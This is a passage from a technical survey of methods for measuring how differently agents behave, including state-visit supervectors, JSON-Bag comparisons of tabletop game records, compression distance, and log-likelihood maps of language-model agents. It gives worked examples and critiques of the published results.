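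Policy supervectors can also miss graded differences, because only the component means are adjusted for each agent. Suppose one component covers Top's route and another covers Left's, and agents A and B have the same average position within each component but differ in how often they are there. Neither agent's means would move, so the distance between A and B would be zero. Real components overlap, which would usually leave some difference, but a frequency gap of 0.40 can still almost disappear. Kanervisto and colleagues mention that the weights and covariances could be adjusted too, but they changed only the means so that they could use the simple distance formula.

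### Tests on control tasks

Kanervisto and colleagues tested the method on five standard control tasks: Pendulum, CartPole, Acrobot, LunarLander and BipedalWalker. On each task, they trained three agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far each update changes the policy. They saved 100 versions of each agent during training and measured the distances between them, using 10, 25, 50 or 100 trajectories per version. They repeated the sampling three times.

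They compared supervectors with four other descriptions of the same recordings.

| Method | How it describes an agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Policy supervector, 64 components | Shifts in the means of a shared mixture | More stable with few trajectories |
| Single Gaussian | Mean and spread of visited states | Tracked differences in return, but needed many trajectories |
| Discriminator | A neural network trained to tell one agent's states from the others' | Tracked differences in return, but needed many trajectories |
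| Counts in ten intervals per variable | Share of visits in each cell | Stable, but exceeded 64 GB of memory on BipedalWalker |
| Trajectory encoder | A neural network's summary of each sequence of states | Performed poorly and trained slowly |

The number of components mattered, and in some tasks one to four gave the most stable results.

The tests show stability more clearly than accuracy. The researchers measured each method's error against the distances the same method produced from 100 trajectories, so a method that was consistently wrong would have done well. They checked accuracy by testing whether distances correlated with differences in return. That is reasonable for versions of an agent that is still improving, but it can't show whether a metric separates agents with equal returns, which is the main reason to have one. They also left action-based methods out of this comparison because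 they had already judged those methods unreliable.

### A map of training

Kanervisto and colleagues then used supervectors to compare roughly 30,000 policies from four training algorithms. PPO and advantage actor-critic (A2C) repeatedly adjust one policy towards higher reward. NEAT and CMA-ES are evolutionary methods, which try many variations and build on the best. The researchers drew a map for each task with t-SNE, which places similar items close together.

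The evolutionary methods covered wide areas of the maps, while PPO and A2C stayed in smaller ones. In harder tasks such as BipedalWalker, successive PPO policies formed thin trails, which the researchers called "worms", and A2C policies formed small clouds. This fits the algorithms, since PPO restricts each update and A2C doesn't. The areas covered are less informative, because t-SNE doesn't preserve large distances well and the maps included only one run of each evolutionary method.

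Measurements that didn't rely on the maps supported the finding about PPO. Agents generally travelled further in total when PPO's limit on updates was looser. Behaviour also tended to change less per update as returns improved. In a separate experiment, agents learned to imitate an expert from ten recorded trajectories. Their distance from the expert tended to fall as their returns rose. The correlation averaged −0.465 but varied considerably between runs.

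### Where comparing actions worked better

State comparison did less well for controlling training. Kanervisto and colleagues built a grid world with five actions at each position, of which one moved the agent forward and earned a reward, two sent it back to the start, and two did nothing. They removed PPO's usual limit on policy changes and instead stopped each round of updates when the new policy was too far from the old one. They measured that distance by the largest total variation between the two policies' action probabilities in any state, by comparing single Gaussians fitted to the states each policy visited, or by comparing supervectors.

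Over 50 repetitions, all three limits did better than no limit. The researchers judged the action distance best suited to the task, even though they had designed the grid to resemble the doorway case. The Gaussian version improved slowly but reached the highest final score of the three, while the supervector version learned quickly and then got worse. State comparison was also slower because it needed new episodes after every update, whereas action comparison could reuse recorded states. Ordinary PPO scored notably higher than all of these versions, partly because it made more updates per round.

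Supervectors were more useful for encouraging novelty. In a task where a trap blocked the direct path, rewarding agents for unusual state visits helped them find the way around, whether the visits were summarised with supervectors or a single Gaussian. Rewarding unusual final positions worked slightly better, but the difference was not significant.

### Newer distances between visits

More recent work still compares visits but often replaces the Gaussian mixture. Feiden and Garcke divide the space of state–action pairs into a fixed number of irregular regions and record the share of time spent in each. Adding a variable therefore does not multiply the number of regions, but it does make each region coarser. They tested this description in a quality-diversity algorithm, which collects agents that are both successful and different from one another. The description was competitive with those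 designed for the task in all four walking and maze problems. It beat the best existing general-purpose description in one and matched it in the other three.

*AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) compares agents without dividing the space. It converts each state–action pair into a long list of cosine values with random frequencies, averages the lists over an agent's runs, and measures the straight-line distance between two agents' averages. This distance approximates the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which in this version is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The discrepancy also captures graded differences. A and B differ by 0.40 in how often they take each route, so the discrepancy between them is exactly 0.4 times that between Top and Left.

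The discrepancy's sensitivity depends on a width that sets how close two state–action pairs must be to count as similar. If each agent stays at a single point, the discrepancy is 0.10 when the points are a tenth of a width apart, 0.89 at one width, and about 1.41 at both five and fifty widths. A width that is too small therefore makes moderate and extreme differences look the same. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis kept the width fixed and note that highly random environments may need many trajectories.

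On six control tasks, the method built better collections of agents than five alternatives, measured by a score that combines return with hand-designed categories of behaviour. In Walker2d, however, it seemed to give too much weight to the feet and missed behaviours such as fully lifting the legs. An automatic description of behaviour still depends on which variables make up the state and how they are scaled.

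*Studying Exploration in RL* (Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues, 2025) treats training as a path, using the Wasserstein distance between state–action visits to measure how far apart policies are. It adds up the distances between successive policies and divides the total by the direct distance from the first policy to the last. A ratio of 1 means the agent took the shortest path, and larger values mean it wandered more. An earlier version of the paper, *How does Your RL Agent Explore?* (2024), reports that on a five-by-five grid, SAC needed about 1,480 updates on average and had a ratio of 9.3, while UCRL2 needed only 61 updates but had a ratio of 47.2. Counting updates alone would have suggested that SAC wandered more.

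In Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, the ratios were 1,619 for SAC and 1,881 for another algorithm, DDPG. These values may partly reflect sampling error. Nkhumise and colleagues prove a limit on the error in the path's length, but that limit grows with the number of updates, and both algorithms made more than 22,000.

In *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression*, Fraschini, Tenedini and colleagues (2026) compress neural-network policies with about 1,000 parameters into a few numbers, then search over those numbers for policies that do well on new tasks. An earlier method trained the compression to reproduce each policy's actions, while theirs trains it to reproduce the states that a whole population of policies visits. They also fit Gaussian mixtures to visited states to select varied policies for training, much as Kanervisto and colleagues did.

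Matching two agents' actions doesn't ensure that they visit similar states, because small differences in action can build up over an episode. Under a known bound, the KL divergence between their state visits is at most the episode length times the largest KL divergence between their actions in any state. With 1,000 steps, an action difference of only 0.01 nats allows a visit difference of up to 10 nats. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, compressing policies by their actions failed to produce a useful set, while compressing them by the states they visit succeeded. The two methods performed about equally well in simpler tasks, so small action errors don't always build up.

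### Moving to another environment

Comparing states works even for agents with different controls, such as a program that sets a steering angle and a person who drives the same track with arrow keys. But the agents must share an environment, since a pendulum's angle and a lunar lander's height have no common scale.

The method transfers easily between tasks, since Kanervisto and colleagues used the same procedure in all five control tasks. They rescaled each set of distances to run from 0 to 1, which made repeated measurements comparable. As with the rescaled playstyle distances, values from different games still can't be compared, because each task needs a new mixture with its own variables and components. Even within one task, adding agents to the pool can change the mixture and therefore the distances between the agents already there.

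The path ratio has no units, so Nkhumise and colleagues could use it to compare tasks. For one learning algorithm, the ratio was lowest in a five-by-five grid with frequent rewards and highest in a fifteen-by-fifteen grid with rare rewards. However, the ratio measures how directly one agent learned rather than how differently two agents behave.

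## Comparing whole game records without hand-chosen features

Evolutionary robotics breeds robot controllers by selecting and varying them over many generations. The controllers are usually small neural networks that turn sensor readings into motor commands. When researchers took up novelty search, they had to design a new measure of behaviour for each task. Gomes and Christensen (2013), in *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics*, used two of these hand-made measures as benchmarks. For a swarm learning to gather in one place, they recorded the robots' average distance from the centre of the group and the number of clusters, 50 times per run. For robots learning to share a battery charger, they recorded the number of survivors and the survivors' average energy, movement and distance from the charger. The first measure leaves out whether any robot is charging,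 and the second is meaningless in an arena without a charger.

Comparing whole records avoids the work of choosing features by hand, because the software already has access to every sensor reading or game state. But a complete record also contains a lot of information unrelated to the agent.

### Sensor and motor readings

Doncieux and Mouret (2010), in *Behavioral diversity measures for Evolutionary Robotics*, compared robots using only the values of their sensors and effectors, the parts that act, such as wheels. Three of their measures were:

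- **Hamming distance.** Turn every reading at every time step into a 0 or a 1, join the digits into one long string, and count the positions where two robots' strings differ.
- **Fourier transform.** Treat the readings as signals, break them into waves of different frequencies, and compare the first few coefficients. This makes the description much shorter.
- **State count.** Count how often each combination of 0s and 1s occurs, ignoring the order.

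Gomes and Christensen tested the measures on a simulated robot with nine sensors and three effectors, which had to pick up balls and drop them in a basket. Selection favoured controllers that collected more balls and controllers that behaved unlike the rest. They report that Hamming distance worked best, beating a measure designed for the task, while the other two did significantly worse.

That result is a little surprising, because Hamming distance is very sensitive to timing. If a sensor alternates between 0 and 1, the records of two robots that behave identically but start one step apart differ at every position. A measure can evidently be useful for evolving robots without being a good guide to how similar they are. Doncieux and Mouret also asked people to judge the similarity of behaviours. The measures grouped behaviours broadly as people did, but those closest to human judgement weren't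 clearly the most useful in evolution. A later paper, *Behavioral Diversity with Multiple Behavioral Distances*, proposes averaging several measures, or switching between them at random during a run, instead of picking one.

### Groups of robots

Gomes and Christensen adapted two of these ideas to robot swarms, where a string of every robot's readings would be very long and depend heavily on chance.

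Their *combined state count* rounds each reading to one of three levels and counts how often each combination of levels occurs across all the robots. Twelve readings at three levels each allow 531,441 combinations, but in early tests the robots spent 99% of their time in 10% of the combinations they visited. The method therefore drops any combination that takes up less than 1% of the time. The distance between two swarms is the sum of the absolute differences in their counts, divided by the sum of all the counts. When both swarms have the same total, this equals the total variation distance.

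*Sampled average state* keeps some of the order of events. It divides the run into equal time windows and averages each reading over all the robots in each window. The distance between two swarms is the sum of the absolute differences between their averages.

In the gathering task, seven robots had to form a single cluster in an arena three metres square. In the charging task, three robots had to take turns at a station that held one robot at a time. Breeding for success alone tends to get stuck there, either with robots that stand still to save energy or with one robot that occupies the charger while the others' batteries run down. Gomes and Christensen weighted selection 70% on novelty and 30% on success, and ran each method ten times.

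In the gathering task, the hand-made measure finished significantly ahead of only the state count. In the charging task, it finished ahead of all the generic measures, but every version that rewarded novelty did better than breeding for success alone. Sampled average state did significantly better with 50 windows than with one in the charging task, while the number of windows made no significant difference in the gathering task. Gomes and Christensen suggest that the charging task needs a sequence of different behaviours, first finding the charger and then sharing it, which a single average can't represent.

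The state count was the weakest generic measure in both tasks. As the robots evolved, each controller visited more states, but the number it shared with other controllers did not grow as fast. Two swarms with no states in common are always at the maximum distance of 1, even if their readings are nearly the same. Sampled average state doesn't have this problem, but it requires runs of equal length. It also works badly when robots divide the labour, because if one robot is charging while two explore, the average describes something that none of them is doing.

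These measures work for any task the same robot attempts, but they can't be used to compare robots with different sensors. Sensor readings can also omit things that matter to the task. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2014) therefore derives descriptions of behaviour from a formal account of the agents and their environment, which can include features of the surroundings and relations between objects. In three group tasks, these descriptions performed about as well as hand-made ones, though someone still had to write the formal account.

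### JSON-Bag step by step

Digital board games come with something close to a formal account already, because the program has to store every card, piece and score. Nguyen, Perez-Liebana and Lucas (2025), in *JSON-Bag*, compare games using this stored data. Their method has six steps:

1. Save every state of a game as JSON, a common text format that stores data as named fields.
2. Turn each value into a *token* that includes the names of the fields leading to it. In the card game 7 Wonders, two players with two wood each produce the token `playerResources.Wood.2` twice. An ordered version adds each player's position in the list, giving `playerResources[0].Wood.2` and `playerResources[1].Wood.2`.
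3. Count how often each token occurs in the whole game.
4. Divide the counts by their total, so that they add up to 1.
5. Average these shares over all of an agent's games to make a *prototype* of the agent.
6. Compare two prototypes, or one game and a prototype, by Jensen–Shannon distance.

Nguyen and colleagues write that a Jensen–Shannon value of 1 means identical distributions. This is a slip: identical distributions have a value of 0.

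Suppose the program for the five-by-five grid stores the player's column and row, each numbered from 0 to 4. The start cell produces the tokens `column.0` and `row.0`, and each nine-cell route produces 18 tokens. The table gives the average count of each token per game for Top, Left, A, which takes Top's route 50% of the time, and B, which takes it 90% of the time.

| Token | Top | Left | A | B |
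|---|---|---|---|---|
| `column.0` | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1.4 |
| `column.4` | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4.6 |
| `row.0` | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4.6 |
| `row.4` | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Each of the other six | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After dividing by 18, the Jensen–Shannon distance in base 2 is 0.483 between Top and Left and 0.194 between A and B. The method detects the graded difference between A and B, but the distance is only about half the 0.383 obtained by comparing the routes directly. Much of the loss occurs because separate tokens for columns and rows don't record which column went with which row. For games played on a grid, Nguyen and colleagues suggest joining the coordinates into a single token, which here would raise the distances to 0.882 and 0.338.

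A prototype is much like a state-visit distribution broken into its parts, and it misses some of the same differences between agents. For example, Stay and Switch have identical prototypes because they visit every cell equally often, even though they link the two halves of the route differently. This is less of a problem in card games, where a player's deck or hand reflects earlier choices. Prototypes in these games also reflect timing, because a card held from the first turn appears in more states than one drawn near the end.

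The procedure works on any game that can save its states as JSON, but the distances are useful only within a single game. A prototype from Dominion and one from Connect4 have few or no tokens in common, so the distance between them would be about 1 whichever agents played.

### Tests on six tabletop games

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method with five agents on three card games (7 Wonders, Dominion, and Sea Salt and Paper), the dice game Can't Stop, Connect4, and Dots and Boxes. One agent moved at random. Another, one-step look-ahead (OSLA), tried each possible move and took the one that led to the best position. The other three used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which simulates possible continuations. One of these had the same settings in every game, and the other two were tuned to each game with 64 or 128 milliseconds per decision.

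Each agent played 500 games against copies of itself. The researchers built prototypes from half of the games, then tested whether each remaining game's nearest prototype belonged to the agent that played it. For comparison, they also chose 8 to 47 features by hand for each game, such as its length and final scores, and measured the Euclidean distance between games using those features. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.20.

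| Game | Hand-made features | JSON-Bag | JSON-Bag tokens in a random forest | Correlation with policy distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Wonders | 0.696 | 0.742 | 0.785 | 0.88 |
| Dominion | 0.911 | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.77 |
| Sea Salt and Paper | 0.425 | 0.718 | 0.726 | 0.62 |
| Can't Stop | 0.474 | 0.493 | 0.548 | 0.97 |
| Connect4 | 0.476 | 0.644 | 0.868 | 0.62 |
| Dots and Boxes | 0.702 | 0.509 | 0.716 | 0.81 |

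The largest gain over hand-made features was in Sea Salt and Paper, probably partly because the hand-made features were weak. Counting individual characters in the JSON text, including brackets and commas, also beat them in that game, scoring 0.525. Nguyen and colleagues expect that hand-made features would win if someone put more effort into them.

In Dots and Boxes, hand-made features were clearly better than JSON-Bag. The number of turns alone identified the agent 61% of the time, against 51% for JSON-Bag, even though JSON-Bag had the same information. JSON-Bag did worse because it treats `turnCount.8` and `turnCount.12` as unrelated tokens. The same problem affects any quantity with many possible values, such as scores and coins, and differences of degree often show up in these quantities.

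A random forest, which combines many decision trees, did much better with the same tokens in Connect4 and Dots and Boxes, so the records contained information that the plain distance did not use well. But a random forest learns from labelled examples which tokens separate a given set of agents. It predicts which agent played a game and doesn't supply a distance that would apply to new agents.

JSON-Bag needs few games to detect large differences between agents. With three games per agent in the prototypes, accuracy in Dominion was 0.906, nearly as high as with 250. In Dots and Boxes it was 0.280, not far above guessing. Nguyen and colleagues argue that failure on hard cases is acceptable because the agents probably behave alike. But in Dots and Boxes, counting turns distinguishes the agents more accurately than JSON-Bag does with all 250 games, so similar behaviour can't be the whole explanation.

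*Game-Agnostic Value Functions through Automatic JSON Feature Extraction* (Nguyen and Perez-Liebana, 2026) addresses the problem with numbers by also counting a token that ends in 12 as 12 copies of a plain token. Two turn counts then overlap in proportion to their size. However, large numbers can outweigh everything else, since a score of 300 would add 300 tokens to the bag.

Their main aim was to choose moves rather than compare agents. For each player position, they made a prototype from the games that position won. They then built an agent that picks the move that brings the game so far closest to its own position's prototype, relative to the other prototypes. Against opponents that simply maximised the game's score, this agent did best when a random forest had first selected the roughly 100 tokens that best predicted the winner. In Dominion, selecting tokens raised its average result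 from 0.233 to 0.981, on a scale from −1 (always losing) to 1 (always winning).

Most tokens in a game record are evidently noise for any one purpose. But keeping only the tokens that predict the winner would be wrong for comparing behaviour, because it would favour differences in strength over differences in style. Selecting tokens also means choosing features, which the method was meant to avoid.

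A record can also omit important information. The same agent did badly in Sea Salt and Paper, averaging −0.717, whereas four equally strong players would average about −0.5. Nguyen and Perez-Liebana point out that the program doesn't store the value of a player's current hand. A person would work out that value from the combination of cards, which separate token counts can't represent.

### Agreement with policy distance

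Nguyen and colleagues checked the distances by comparing them with policy distance. They generated states by random play, estimated each agent's action probabilities in those states, and averaged the Jensen–Shannon distances between the agents' probabilities. The correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.62 in both Connect4 and Sea Salt and Paper to 0.97 in Can't Stop.

This is encouraging, but five agents make only ten pairs per game. Even if the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.62 would run from about zero to 0.90. They aren't independent, because each agent appears in four of them. The random agent may account for much of the agreement, since almost any measure would place it far from the rest. The policy distance also relies on states from random play, including some that competent players might never reach. The researchers say they used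 random play to save computation, and acknowledge that states from the agents' own games might give a better distance.

The more convincing evidence comes from a pair of agents that the method failed to separate. In Dots and Boxes, neither JSON-Bag nor the hand-made features could distinguish OSLA from the tuned MCTS agent with 64 milliseconds per move. OSLA looks a single move ahead, while the MCTS agent searches a tree up to three levels deep. Yet of all the pairs in that game, they had the smallest JSON-Bag distance and policy distance. When Nguyen and colleagues had them play each other 200 times, each won about half. These results and the small policy distance suggest that the small JSON-Bag distance reflects a real similarity in how the two agents play.

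### Seeds and rules

The same tokens also identify things unrelated to the agent. Nguyen and colleagues had one tuned MCTS agent play every game under four rule settings, such as board sizes or card values. They then repeated the test with four random *seeds*, the starting values for a program's random number generator, which determine shuffles and dice rolls. They left Connect4 and Dots and Boxes out of the seed test. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time in either test.

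| Game | Agent (of five) | Rule setting (of four) | Seed (of four) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Wonders | 0.742 | 0.546 | 0.942 |
| Dominion | 0.938 | 1.000 | 0.350 |
| Sea Salt and Paper | 0.718 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| Can't Stop | 0.493 | 0.977 | 0.922 |
| Connect4 | 0.644 | 1.000 | – |
| Dots and Boxes | 0.509 | 1.000 | – |

JSON-Bag identified the rule setting more accurately than it identified the agent in every game except 7 Wonders. It also identified the seed more accurately than it identified the agent in three of the four games with a seed test. So if two research groups recorded the same agent, but one used a slightly larger board, the distance between their recordings could be greater than the distance between recordings of two quite different agents.

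Removing fields that give the answer away doesn't solve this. The researchers had already done so, including the board-size variable in Connect4 and any information about each player's Wonder in 7 Wonders, which the seed determines. Accuracy was still 1.000 for Connect4 and 0.942 for 7 Wonders. In Connect4, this is probably because a larger board has squares, and therefore tokens, that a smaller one lacks.

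Researchers therefore have to record agents under the same rules and on the same set of seeds before attributing a distance to the agents themselves. Using a fresh seed for every game also works if there are enough games to average out the luck, but with only a few games per agent it adds a lot of noise. Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas (2025), in *Seeding for Success*, measured how much randomness affects the outcomes of 15 tabletop games. They found that playing mirror games on the same seed usefully reduces the error in experiments on win rates, and the same should hold for behavioural distances. The benefit of matching seeds depends on the game. Seeds had less effect on the outcome in Dominion than in the other games with randomness that Nguyen and colleagues tested, which fits the low accuracy of 0.350.

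Opponents also need to be matched, because a saved state describes every player. In these tests each agent played only copies of itself, so the distances compare games among four OSLA players with games among four MCTS players. If only one player changed, much of the record would still describe the other three, and the distance would probably be smaller.

### Compression distance

Another way to compare records requires no tokens at all. Programs such as gzip shorten a file by replacing repeated passages with references to earlier ones. If two records have a lot in common, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. *Normalised compression distance*, which Cilibrasi and Vitányi introduced in *Clustering by compression* (2005), is

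NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)),

where C is the compressed length and xy is one record followed by the other. Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026), in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*, illustrate it with short strings. Suppose "ababa" and "babab" each compress to 4 bytes and "abcefg" to 5. If the first two take 5 bytes together, their distance is (5 − 4)/4 = 0.25. If "ababa" and "abcefg" take 8 bytes together, their distance is (8 − 4)/5 = 0.80. Values should run from 0 to about 1, although Cilibrasi and Vitányi found that gzip and another program, bzip2, sometimes exceeded 1.

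In 2009, Faustino Gomez used compression distance to encourage variety among agents in a box-pushing puzzle. According to Gomes and Christensen, it did slightly better there than Hamming distance but took much more computation. Nguyen and colleagues began by applying compression distance to the raw JSON text of their games, but found that it behaved inconsistently and sometimes failed for no reason they could identify.

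One possible reason is the length of the records. Gzip usually searches for repeated passages only within the previous 32 kilobytes, called its window. A game saved as JSON can easily be longer, because every state repeats every field name. If so, when gzip reaches a passage in the second record, the matching passage in the first is out of range. In the extreme case, joining a long record to an exact copy of itself doubles the compressed length C, so the distance is (2C − C)/C = 1, when it should be close to 0. Hurwitz and colleagues therefore advise that the two records together should fit within the compressor's window. If some games in a collection fit and others don't, the results would look much like those Nguyen and colleagues describe, though they don't identify the cause.

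Borbely (2015), in *On Normalized Compression Distance and Large Malware*, measured how file length affects the classification of malicious Android programs. The task was to assign each of 500 files, some larger than 10 megabytes, to one of four families, using one example of each family. Accuracy was little better than guessing with bzip2 (29.8%) and zlib (33.3%), which uses the same method as gzip. LZMA (59.7%) and PPMZ (44.4%) did better because they can use matches from further back in the data. On files under 200 kilobytes, bzip2 was the most accurate compressor at 89.7%, while zlib reached only 37.9%.

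Borbely also tried cutting the two files into chunks and interleaving them, which brings similar passages closer together. This raised bzip2's score from 29.8% to as much as 46.4% on the full set, and placing each chunk beside its closest match raised it to 52.2%, but small chunks made zlib worse. Game records would suit interleaving quite well, because alternating them turn by turn would put the same stage of both games side by side. Measuring the distance from each record to itself is a quick way to check whether a compressor can handle records of that length.

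A better compressor wouldn't remove the confound with seeds. Two games that start from the same shuffle have the same opening hands, which a compressor can store once, whoever is playing. Such problems are also harder to find with compression distance, because a compressed length can't be broken down into the contributions of individual tokens. With JSON-Bag, a researcher who gets a surprisingly large distance can list the tokens that contribute most and see whether they concern the players' choices or the size of the board.

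## Scoring recorded actions instead of running each agent

Edit distance, state-visit distributions and JSON-Bag require recordings of each agent's own play. These are expensive to collect for language-model agents, because a single episode can take dozens of calls to a large model. Fujikawa and colleagues instead record a few hundred episodes once, then measure the probability each agent assigns to the recorded actions. They call the result an *Agent Behavior Map*.

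The idea comes from comparing language models as predictors of text. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) described 1,018 models by the log-probability each gave to the same 10,000 passages. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, extended this to responses that follow a prompt. Agents are harder to compare this way because an agent's earlier actions determine the situations it faces later, so a recorded history may be one that the agent being compared would never have produced.

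### How the scoring works

The recordings, or *reference trajectories*, can come from any source, including other researchers' published logs. They contain the task, the observations and the actions, but not the recording agent's reasoning. At each step, the harness of the agent being compared builds the model's input from the history so far, as it would in live play. The researchers then compute the log-probability that the model gives to the next recorded action, without having the model choose an action or running the environment.

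The next step, *centring*, subtracts each agent's average log-probability from each of its log-probabilities. The distance D between two agents is the square root of the mean squared difference between their centred values.

Suppose a recording has four steps. Agent X gives the recorded actions log-probabilities of −1, −2, −1 and −2, while agent Y gives them −2, −3, −2 and −3. Centring subtracts each agent's average, −1.5 for X and −2.5 for Y. Both lists become 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, so the distance between the agents is zero. Yet X is about 2.7 times as likely as Y to take the recorded action at each step, and about 55 times as likely to take all four. A third agent, Z, has log-probabilities of −2, −1, −2 and −1. It has the same average as X, but the distance between them is 1. Without centring, Y and Z would both be at a distance of 1 from X.

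Centring therefore discards how well an agent agrees with the recordings overall. It keeps how much more or less likely the agent is to take each recorded action than the average recorded action. The discarded part can reflect a real difference in behaviour, since Y might act more randomly than X or have a strong habit that never appears in the recordings.

The method also ignores how an agent divides its probability among actions not in the recording. If two agents each give the recorded action a probability of 0.2, they get the same score at that step, even if one would otherwise open a drawer and the other would leave the room. Only a recording that includes one of those alternatives can distinguish them.

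### What the distance estimates

The distance is meant to approximate the *trajectory KL*, the KL divergence between the agents' distributions of whole episodes. For agents i and j, it is

K(i, j) = Eᵢ Σ KL(πᵢ(·|hₜ) ‖ πⱼ(·|hₜ)),

where hₜ is the history before action t, the sum runs over the steps of an episode, and Eᵢ averages over episodes that agent i plays. In words, let agent i play, compare the two agents' action probabilities at every step, and add up the differences. The environment's own randomness cancels out because it is the same for both agents. Measuring this directly requires every agent to play and every other agent to score its episodes, which for 100 agents means 9,900 sets of scores.

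For two nearly identical distributions, KL is about half the variance of the difference between their log-probabilities. D² is that variance for a single step, so

K(i, j) ≈ (T̄/2) · D²,

where T̄ is the average number of steps in a recording. Another version adds up the log-probabilities over each episode before centring, then takes half the squared distance between the resulting episode scores.

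For agents A and B in the grid game, which take Top's route 50% and 90% of the time, the trajectory KL averages 0.439 nats over the two directions. With unlimited recordings, the estimates would be:

| Who made the recordings | Estimate from steps | Estimate from whole episodes |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, half each | 0.509 | 0.507 |
| A only | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| Top only | 0.151 | 0 |

The last estimate is zero because Top always plays the same episode, so nothing varies after centring. The method can detect a graded difference, but the size of the estimate depends heavily on who made the recordings.

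Fujikawa and colleagues prove limits on four sources of error. For the version based on steps, they are:

| Source of error | Limit | Reason for the error |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | ε³T/6 | The variance rule holds only for nearly identical agents |
| Mismatched histories | λTε²/2 | The recordings contain situations that the agents would reach more or less often |
| Centring | μ²/(2T̄) | One agent agrees with the recordings more than the other does |
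| Sampling | About 3Tε²u | The number of recordings, N, is finite, and u shrinks in proportion to 1/√N |

T is the maximum episode length, and ε is the largest difference between the agents' log-probabilities for any action in any situation. The mismatch λ is the largest total variation distance between the recordings and either agent's own episodes, and μ is the average difference between the agents' total log-probabilities for a recorded episode. For whole episodes, each limit is larger by a factor of roughly the episode length, so the researchers mainly use the step-based version.

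These limits are useful only for very similar agents. If ε is 0.1 and episodes last 20 steps, the trajectory KL can't exceed 0.1 nats and the approximation error can't exceed 0.0033. But for A and B, ε is 1.609, and the limit on the approximation error is 5.6 nats, more than ten times the true value. The guarantee is also meaningless if the recordings have no episodes in common with an agent's own play, because λ is then 1 and the limit on the error from this mismatch alone equals the largest trajectory KL that ε allows.

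### Eight models

The guarantee doesn't cover most pairs of agents, so the researchers also tested the distances directly. Eight language models each played the same 988 household tasks in ALFWorld, and every model scored all 7,904 episodes. This gave a measured trajectory KL for each of the 28 pairs. The rank correlation between the estimates and the measured values was 0.95 for the step-based version and 0.94 for the whole-episode version.

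The estimates were too large by a median factor of 7.5 for steps and 74 for whole episodes. Increasing the number of recordings from 100 to 3,200 made the estimates much steadier, but the median factor for steps stayed between 7.5 and 7.6. The distances therefore rank pairs of models in roughly the right order but don't give the true size of the differences.

The correlation of 0.95 probably overstates how well the method works, because the recordings included each model's own play. When the researchers used recordings by only two of the eight models, the rank correlation fell to 0.88. That is still high, but the 28 pairs are not independent, because each model appears in seven of them.

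### One hundred models

The larger study placed 100 open-weight models on a map, using 500 ALFWorld episodes that two models had recorded. It then predicted each model's success from that of its nearest neighbours on the map. These predictions were weakest on the web tasks of MiniWoB++, partly because of the prediction method. A regression on the models' map coordinates doubled the correlation there to 0.56, but parameter count alone still predicted success better. For average success across all four benchmarks, the coordinates and parameter count together gave a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.74 for parameter count alone.

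The average that centring removes was a weak predictor by itself, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.33. But keeping it in the coordinates did little harm to the predictions and sometimes improved them, so these results don't show that centring is necessary.

The researchers also ran all 100 models and compared their action sequences in four ways. The table shows how much more similar a model was to its five nearest neighbours on the map than to the other models, measured in standard deviations of the behavioural distance over all pairs. The figures in brackets show what remained after a regression removed the effects of success rate and parameter count.

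| What the measure compares | ALFWorld | TextWorld | BFCL | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often each type of action occurs | 0.52 (0.22) | 0.33 (0.04) | 0.18 (0.04) | 0.24 (0.03) |
| The whole sequence, by edit distance | 0.88 (0.61) | 0.52 (0.18) | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.38 (0.09) |
| Which pairs of actions occur in succession | 0.96 (0.68) | 0.54 (0.23) | 0.38 (0.20) | 0.50 (0.31) |
| The first action | 0.61 (0.31) | 0.21 (−0.13) | 0.32 (0.13) | 0.50 (0.31) |

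On all four measures in ALFWorld, neighbours on the map acted more alike than models with similar success rates. The edit-distance figures were 0.88 for neighbours and 0.65 for models with similar success rates. Neighbours from different model families also acted alike, so the map reflects more than model family.

The evidence is weaker in the other environments, where much of the similarity disappears after controlling for success rate and parameter count. The remaining similarity is mostly in short-range habits, such as which action follows another. This is to be expected, because the coordinates come from the probability of a single next action. Some of these habits carried over from household tasks to web pages, even though the map predicted success on web pages poorly.

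The similarity also faded with distance on the map and had disappeared by about the 30th-nearest neighbour. The map can therefore help find agents that act alike, but it does not reliably measure how different two distant agents are. Each model attempted each task only once, and Fujikawa and colleagues did not compare the differences between neighbours with the variation between one model's own runs. That variation can be considerable, since *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that success rates from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

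### Adding up changes to the harness

The same coordinates can show how a harness changes an agent. Oyama and colleagues found that repeating a prompt and adding "Let's think step by step" each shift a language model's coordinates, and that making both changes shifts them by roughly the sum of the two. Fujikawa and colleagues tested whether the same holds for four harness components: retrieving relevant older steps, summarising the history, rewriting a plan before each action, and reasoning before each action.

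They measured the shift from a basic harness to one with a single added component. They then added two of these shifts to predict the coordinates of a harness with both components. The table gives medians over five such combinations. A cosine of 1 means the predicted and measured shifts point in the same direction. The relative error is the length of the difference between them divided by the length of the measured shift.

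| Benchmark | Models | Cosine | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | 12 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| SWE-Bench (software repair) | 6 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 6 | 0.63 | 0.97 |

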